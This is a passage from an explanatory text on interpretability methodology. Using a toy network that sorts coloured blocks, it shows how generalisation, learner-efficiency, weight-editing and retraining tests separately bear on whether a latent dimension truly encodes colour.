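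A perfect reconstruction is thus compatible with very different internal factors. The networks are tiny and each produces one image, and visitors' choices may have favoured images that varied in meaningful ways, so the result doesn't show that large models are organised like the trained skull network. But inferring separate factors from good outputs requires further evidence, such as the effect of changing the weights.

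### One imposed factor under each test

Suppose a network sorts pictures of toy blocks into two bins. Each block is red or blue, and is a cube, cylinder or cone. Red cubes belong in the left bin and all other blocks in the right. During training, colour labels tie one latent dimension to colour, and the pictures include every combination of colour and shape except red cones. The table shows what the network's results would mean.

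| Test | If the network passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The dimension gives the colour of new blocks of familiar kinds | The code contains colour for those kinds | Training missed its target |
| The dimension gives "red" for red cones | Its colour reading extends to a new pairing | The reading depends on shape |
| A new learner finds the odd colour among three blocks from fewer examples than it needs with a rotated copy of the code | The format suits comparisons of colour | The format gives this learner no advantage, though colour may still be present |
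| Changing the dimension from "blue" to "red" sends blue cubes left but leaves blue cylinders on the right | The network uses the dimension as colour | The network ignores it, reads colour elsewhere as well, or received an unrealistic value |
| Networks retrained without colour labels usually give colour its own dimension, and untrained ones do not | Such networks form the factor without the labels | The labels were needed in this setting |

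The results can disagree. For example, the labelled dimension might give the right colour for every block, including red cones, even though changing it never affects the bin. The code then contains colour in a general form, but the network gets its answer from somewhere else, such as a supposed shape dimension that also carries information about colour. Copying the other dimensions from a red cube into a blue one, while holding the labelled dimension fixed, would test this.

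The prediction about cylinders makes the editing test harder to pass. An edit that simply pushed the network towards the left bin would move the blue cubes as expected, but it would also move the cylinders.

The first four tests cannot show that the network would have formed the colour dimension without colour labels, because the labels were present throughout its training. If 18 out of 20 networks retrained without those labels gave colour its own dimension, the labels were largely unnecessary. The sorting rule might still have been responsible, since a network needs some information about colour to pick out red cubes. Training another 20 networks to sort the same blocks by shape alone would show whether colour gets its own dimension when the task does not require it.
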